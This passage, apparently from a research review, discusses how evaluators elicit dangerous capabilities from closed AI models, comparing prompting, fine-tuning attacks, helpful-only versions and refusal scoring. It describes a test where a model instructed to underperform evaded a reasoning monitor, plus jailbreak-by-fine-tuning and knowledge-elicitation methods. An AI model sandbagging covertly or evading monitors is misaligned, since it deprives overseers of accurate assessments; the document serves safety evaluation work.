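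How researchers plant a behaviour can also determine which tool works best. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compared ways of training models with planted behaviours. It found that the training method's effect on how easily internal tools could read the models was mostly inconsistent across behaviours, tools and model architectures. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

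Casademunt, Cywiński and Tran (2026) studied open models from Chinese developers in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, so the knowledge is still there. Three methods most reliably produced more truthful answers: leaving out the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the model's, including a few example answers, and fine-tuning the model on general examples of honesty. The first two changed only the text given to the model.

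The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Here, prompts and fine-tuning were both among the best methods for undoing suppression that a developer had chosen for its own reasons. This is closer to the result for refusal training than to the one for unlearning, which makes sense because these models sometimes give the right answer without an attack.

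## What can these results say about closed models?

The method of tampering with a model to find out what it can do carries over best from open models to closed ones, because a closed model's developer has the weights and can run the same tests. The pattern that fine-tuning usually reveals at least as much as prompts plausibly holds for closed models too, but there is little direct evidence that it does. The average gap measured on open models is not a sound correction to add to a closed model's black-box score.

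### Testing versions that don't refuse

A developer that fine-tunes its own model doesn't have to assume that the model resembles Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A large developer can do this fine-tuning thoroughly, as OpenAI did when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could before release. For closed models, recent system cards (the reports that developers publish alongside new models) describe a milder test, in which the developer evaluates a "helpful-only" version that lacks the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

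According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only one of seven companies, Anthropic, had reported a controlled trial of how much its model helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. With the safeguards in place, the trial could have measured Claude's refusals instead of its ability.

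Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same approach on a larger scale. Refusals had lowered the scores on several biology tests, so Anthropic took some of its results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model. That snapshot still occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic also suspects that its scientific judgement was somewhat worse than the final model's, and says this modestly reduces its confidence in the assessment. Results from a helpful-only version can therefore understate what the released model can do.

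OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for both versions on four tests of biological prediction:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Protein function (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Virus entry into cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 |
| Protein binding (higher is better) | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The helpful-only version did better on two tests and worse on one. The differences are small and may be noise. If GPT-6 Astra refused few of these questions, the result fits what happened with gpt-oss, where removing refusals added little on tasks the model already attempted. For protein function, OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores, which is sensible because either version alone can underestimate the model's capability.

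Helpful-only versions show what a model does when it doesn't refuse, but they wouldn't restore knowledge that a developer had suppressed by unlearning. That would take fine-tuning or another tampering attack. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound and says that further fine-tuning, among other things, could elicit more.

### Adjusting a score for refusals

Developers can also correct for refusals without a second version of the model. On four other biology tests, OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's ordinary score and the score it would get if every refusal counted as correct. The last column gives the expert performance level that OpenAI uses as a warning threshold.

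| Test | Ordinary score (%) | Refusals counted as correct (%) | Threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78 | 63.11 | 31 |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.36 | 45.37 | 54 |
| Hands-on ("tacit") knowledge | 63.33 | 90.00 | 80 |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44 | 63.46 | 36.4 |

The adjustment changes the verdict only for tacit knowledge. That test has 60 questions, so if each was asked once, the model answered 38 correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, instead leaves refused questions out of its own scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The same answers can yield 63%, 86% or 90%, depending on how the evaluator treats refusals.

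Leaving refusals out of a model's score can mislead, because a model doesn't refuse questions at random. In an earlier report, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of an OpenAI model answered every question on a molecular biology test and scored 56.2%. Claude Opus 4 refused over half the questions but scored higher on those it answered. It may have been better at molecular biology, or the questions it refused may have been harder.

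Counting every refusal as correct avoids that problem and gives an upper limit on how much refusals alone could be lowering the score. That limit doesn't account for questions the model answered badly because a developer had suppressed the knowledge or because the model was holding back.

### Does fine-tuning reveal more than prompts on closed models?

The clearest published fine-tuning result on a closed model is now old. As Che and colleagues note, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that as few as ten examples could jailbreak GPT-3.5. Outsiders could fine-tune that model only through OpenAI's service, so keeping the weights private did not by itself prevent a tampering attack.

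It doesn't show that fine-tuning beat the best prompts on GPT-3.5, as the pattern would require. It also can't show how a 2026 model would respond. If fine-tuning through a provider's service fails today, an outsider would struggle to tell whether the model resisted the training or the provider screened out the harmful examples.

The helpful-only results for GPT-6 Astra are more recent, but they test the pattern only loosely, because a helpful-only version is not the product of a short fine-tuning attack and OpenAI did not compare it with the best jailbreak of the released model. The helpful-only version did worse on just one test, but that is enough to show that removing safeguards doesn't guarantee a higher score.

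The evidence for the pattern therefore still comes mostly from open models. In those models, the pattern was strong for unlearned knowledge, weaker for refusals and absent when nothing had been suppressed. Casper's advice to run fine-tuning attacks on closed models too is still good, because a developer that follows it will learn whether the pattern holds for its own model.

### Why an average gap is not a correction

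Suppose researchers measured access gaps of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.65 on five open models. (All numbers here are invented.) The average is 0.30. A closed model scores 0.35 under the best prompts anyone has found, and the evaluator considers a score of 0.70 dangerous. Adding the average gap gives 0.65, so the model appears safe.

However, the closed model's score under tampering would be 0.40 if it resembles the first open model, and 0.85 or 1.00 if it resembles the fourth or fifth. The corrected figure of 0.65 isn't close to any of these. Adding the largest gap instead would be more cautious, but it would flag every model that scored at least 0.05 under prompts, which would make the test nearly useless.

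Measuring more open models would help less than one might expect. If gaps follow a bell curve, the 95% range for one new model from the same population is

average gap ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where n is the number of models measured, s is the standard deviation of their gaps and t is a multiplier that depends on n. In this example, s is 0.26 and t is 2.78, so the range is 0.30 ± 0.80. With 100 models and the same spread, it would still be about 0.30 ± 0.52. The extra models pin down the average, but they don't make individual models any more alike. Even this calculation is generous, because a closed model from a leading developer is not a random draw from the population of open models.

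The real gaps look more consistent, averaging 0.31 across the six unlearned models that could still write normally. But all six began as the same model and lost similar amounts of knowledge. Adding 0.31 to the original Llama model's best score with prompting would give 1.06, above the test's maximum of 1.

The size of the gap depends largely on how much ability the developer has suppressed, which is what the evaluator of a closed model is trying to find out.

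### Differences in size and training

The studies that tampered with larger open models did not measure the gap between black-box and white-box elicitation, so we have no trend to extrapolate to the largest closed models.

A model's training may affect the access gap more than its size does. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers that search for jailbreaks. In one set of tests, half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, and GPT-6 Astra still refused most of them. This kind of training could widen the access gap, because it makes prompts less effective and there is no particular reason to expect it to do the same to fine-tuning. In research on open models, training against fine-tuning left a model exposed to refusal ablation. If closed models behave similarly, a good result on jailbreak tests is weak evidence of what fine-tuning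 would bring out.

### Reasoning and long tasks

In the main experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions after a single message. Current closed models reason at length before answering and can work through long tasks with tools. Their scores depend on how much time they get, which tools they have and how well someone has set up the task.

This leaves more room for prompting to improve. Anthropic writes that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers with a lot of experience using one. A poor result on a long task may come from a poor setup, which a better prompt or tool could fix without access to the weights. Fine-tuning might also help less on long tasks than on multiple-choice questions, since a few steps of training on biology papers could restore facts without improving the model's planning. Neither possibility has been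 tested at the scale of the main experiment.

Some tasks leave no room for a gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploiting known software flaws, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried, so no tampering attack could have raised its score. OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training.

### Refusal training instead of unlearning

The largest access gaps came from unlearned models. On open models trained to refuse, a good multi-turn jailbreak did about as well as fine-tuning. The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 mostly discuss refusals and filters. A closed model that relies on refusals may therefore have a smaller access gap than the unlearned Llama models, if the evaluator has strong jailbreaks.

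An evaluator without strong jailbreaks faces a different problem, because they cannot tell from a refusal whether the model has the ability being tested. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version tried, but fell well short of the ability such a campaign would need. On a similar test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with higher risk, although Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. An outsider who saw only refusals from both models could not have detected this difference.

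### Filters and monitoring

People who use a closed model through its provider interact with a larger system than the model alone. Filters may block a request or an answer, and the provider may monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Experiments that tamper with the bare model don't test these safeguards.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is available to the public and has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. A tampering attack on the weights would give the same result for both, even though a member of the public could get much less out of Fable than a vetted user could get out of Mythos.

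Black-box tests can miss the effect of production classifiers too. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without these classifiers, and notes that they make the deployed system much harder to jailbreak. It has also trained the model to refuse more for users flagged as potentially high-risk, so an evaluator's account may get different answers than an attacker's would.

Testing each layer separately can reveal problems that don't show up in tests of the complete system. OpenAI gave SecureBio versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests on one benchmark of hazardous biology tasks, while versions with full production safeguards refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that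 refused every request even without the classifiers.

An evaluator who could test only the finished product would have seen nothing wrong. A fine-tuning attack would probably not have revealed the problem either, because it removes refusals and so can't show that they were already missing. SecureBio found the problem by sending the same prompts to several configurations, which requires the developer's cooperation but not access to the weights.

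### What outside evaluators have been able to do

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly reports that access is often limited to sending prompts, depends on the developer's discretion, and rarely extends to a model's internals.

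Reports from 2025 and 2026 show what this has meant in practice:

| Evaluator and model | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A week or less | Pre-release testing |
| METR, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 working days | Prompts with visible reasoning, plus internal information |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | About three weeks | Prompts to versions with full, partial and no biological safeguards |

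METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own, so its conclusions depended partly on how well Anthropic had elicited the model's abilities.

SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated release candidates on November 6 and finished its report on November 13, so it had only a week with the versions closest to the final product. Models can change late in development. According to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the UK AI Security Institute found that the early version of Claude Mythos Preview it first tested and the final version differed substantially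 in ability.

The institute also had limited time to test whether GPT-6 Astra could evade systems that monitor its reasoning, and it could not complete the tests that involved long tasks with tools. In the institute's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing.

Outsiders have sometimes been able to do more with closed models than prompt them. Charnock and colleagues cite cases in which companies let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data or see the probabilities it assigned to words. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the UK institute and its US counterpart several versions of their safety classifiers, with details of how these work.

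### The dispute over deeper access

The main argument for deeper access is that it makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI's tests show how easily they could miss one. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the answers the model had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably. Because GPT-6 Astra was following instructions, these results don't show that it would underperform on its own initiative. But fine-tuning undid underperformance in the locked Llama models that Taylor and colleagues tested, so an evaluator worried about underperformance has good reason to want fine-tuning access.

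Deeper access can also make evaluators less likely to overstate a risk, because they can rerun tests and see how the developer ran its own. Developers also find it harder to influence this kind of outside testing by publishing only their most favourable results.

The objections to giving evaluators deeper access to closed models are mostly about security. An evaluator who fine-tunes away a model's safeguards ends up with a dangerous model, along with data and methods that would help an attacker if they leaked. A dishonest evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version. Even word probabilities can reveal confidential details of a model's design, such as the size of its internal layers. Evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

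Someone at the company also has to set up and supervise the access. Charnock and colleagues interpret the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring at least 20 working days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had for Mythos 5.1. A longer evaluation may delay a release or produce results for a version that the developer has since changed.

Some of these risks have partial remedies. A company can let evaluators run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or have them work on its premises. It can also limit each evaluator to the information needed for a particular test. Secure computing environments could eventually let both sides keep their secrets, but they still handle large computations poorly.

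Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, based on their black-box, grey-box and white-box categories. The middle level includes unfiltered fine-tuning. They consider this level clearly feasible today and suggest it for models much more capable than their predecessors.

That seems right, since companies have already granted much of it separately. Their broader argument is less convincing. They reason that because companies often volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks. A company that volunteers to let outsiders send prompts has not shown that it would gain from letting them change the weights. The public gets most of the benefit of deeper access while the company bears most of the burden, so voluntary arrangements may well stop short of what would be worthwhile overall.

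A developer could also run agreed fine-tuning tests itself and let outsiders check the results. This would keep the weights secure, but the outsiders would need to know exactly what the developer had tried. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several companies' reports on chemical and biological tests and found that all of them were weak on listing the conditions used to elicit the model's abilities. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the developer failed to elicit it.

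### What an evaluator with only prompts can conclude

When a prompt elicits a dangerous ability from a closed model, the evaluator doesn't need open-model studies to show that the model has the ability and that users of the same system can elicit it.

When prompts fail to elicit an ability from a closed model, the open-model results are a reason not to report that the model lacks it. The evaluator can report which attacks failed and how much effort went into them, and add that tampering has sometimes revealed far more in open models. Any estimate of how much more it would reveal in this closed model would be a guess.

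Evaluators can still narrow down why a closed model scored low by counting refusals separately from wrong answers, as OpenAI does. GPT-6 Astra's score on published laboratory protocols would have stayed below the expert threshold even if every refusal had been correct, so refusals can't explain that shortfall. This check needs only the model's replies, but it can't rule out that the model held back on the questions it got wrong.

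Evaluators can also ask the developer a few specific questions. Has it tested a helpful-only version, and was that version as capable as the final model? Has it tried to remove any knowledge, or only trained the model to refuse? If it has removed knowledge, did it try to recover it by fine-tuning, and for how long? The answers would be more informative about the closed model than any average from open ones. If the developer has removed knowledge but never tried to recover it, the evaluator should give little weight to a low score from prompting.
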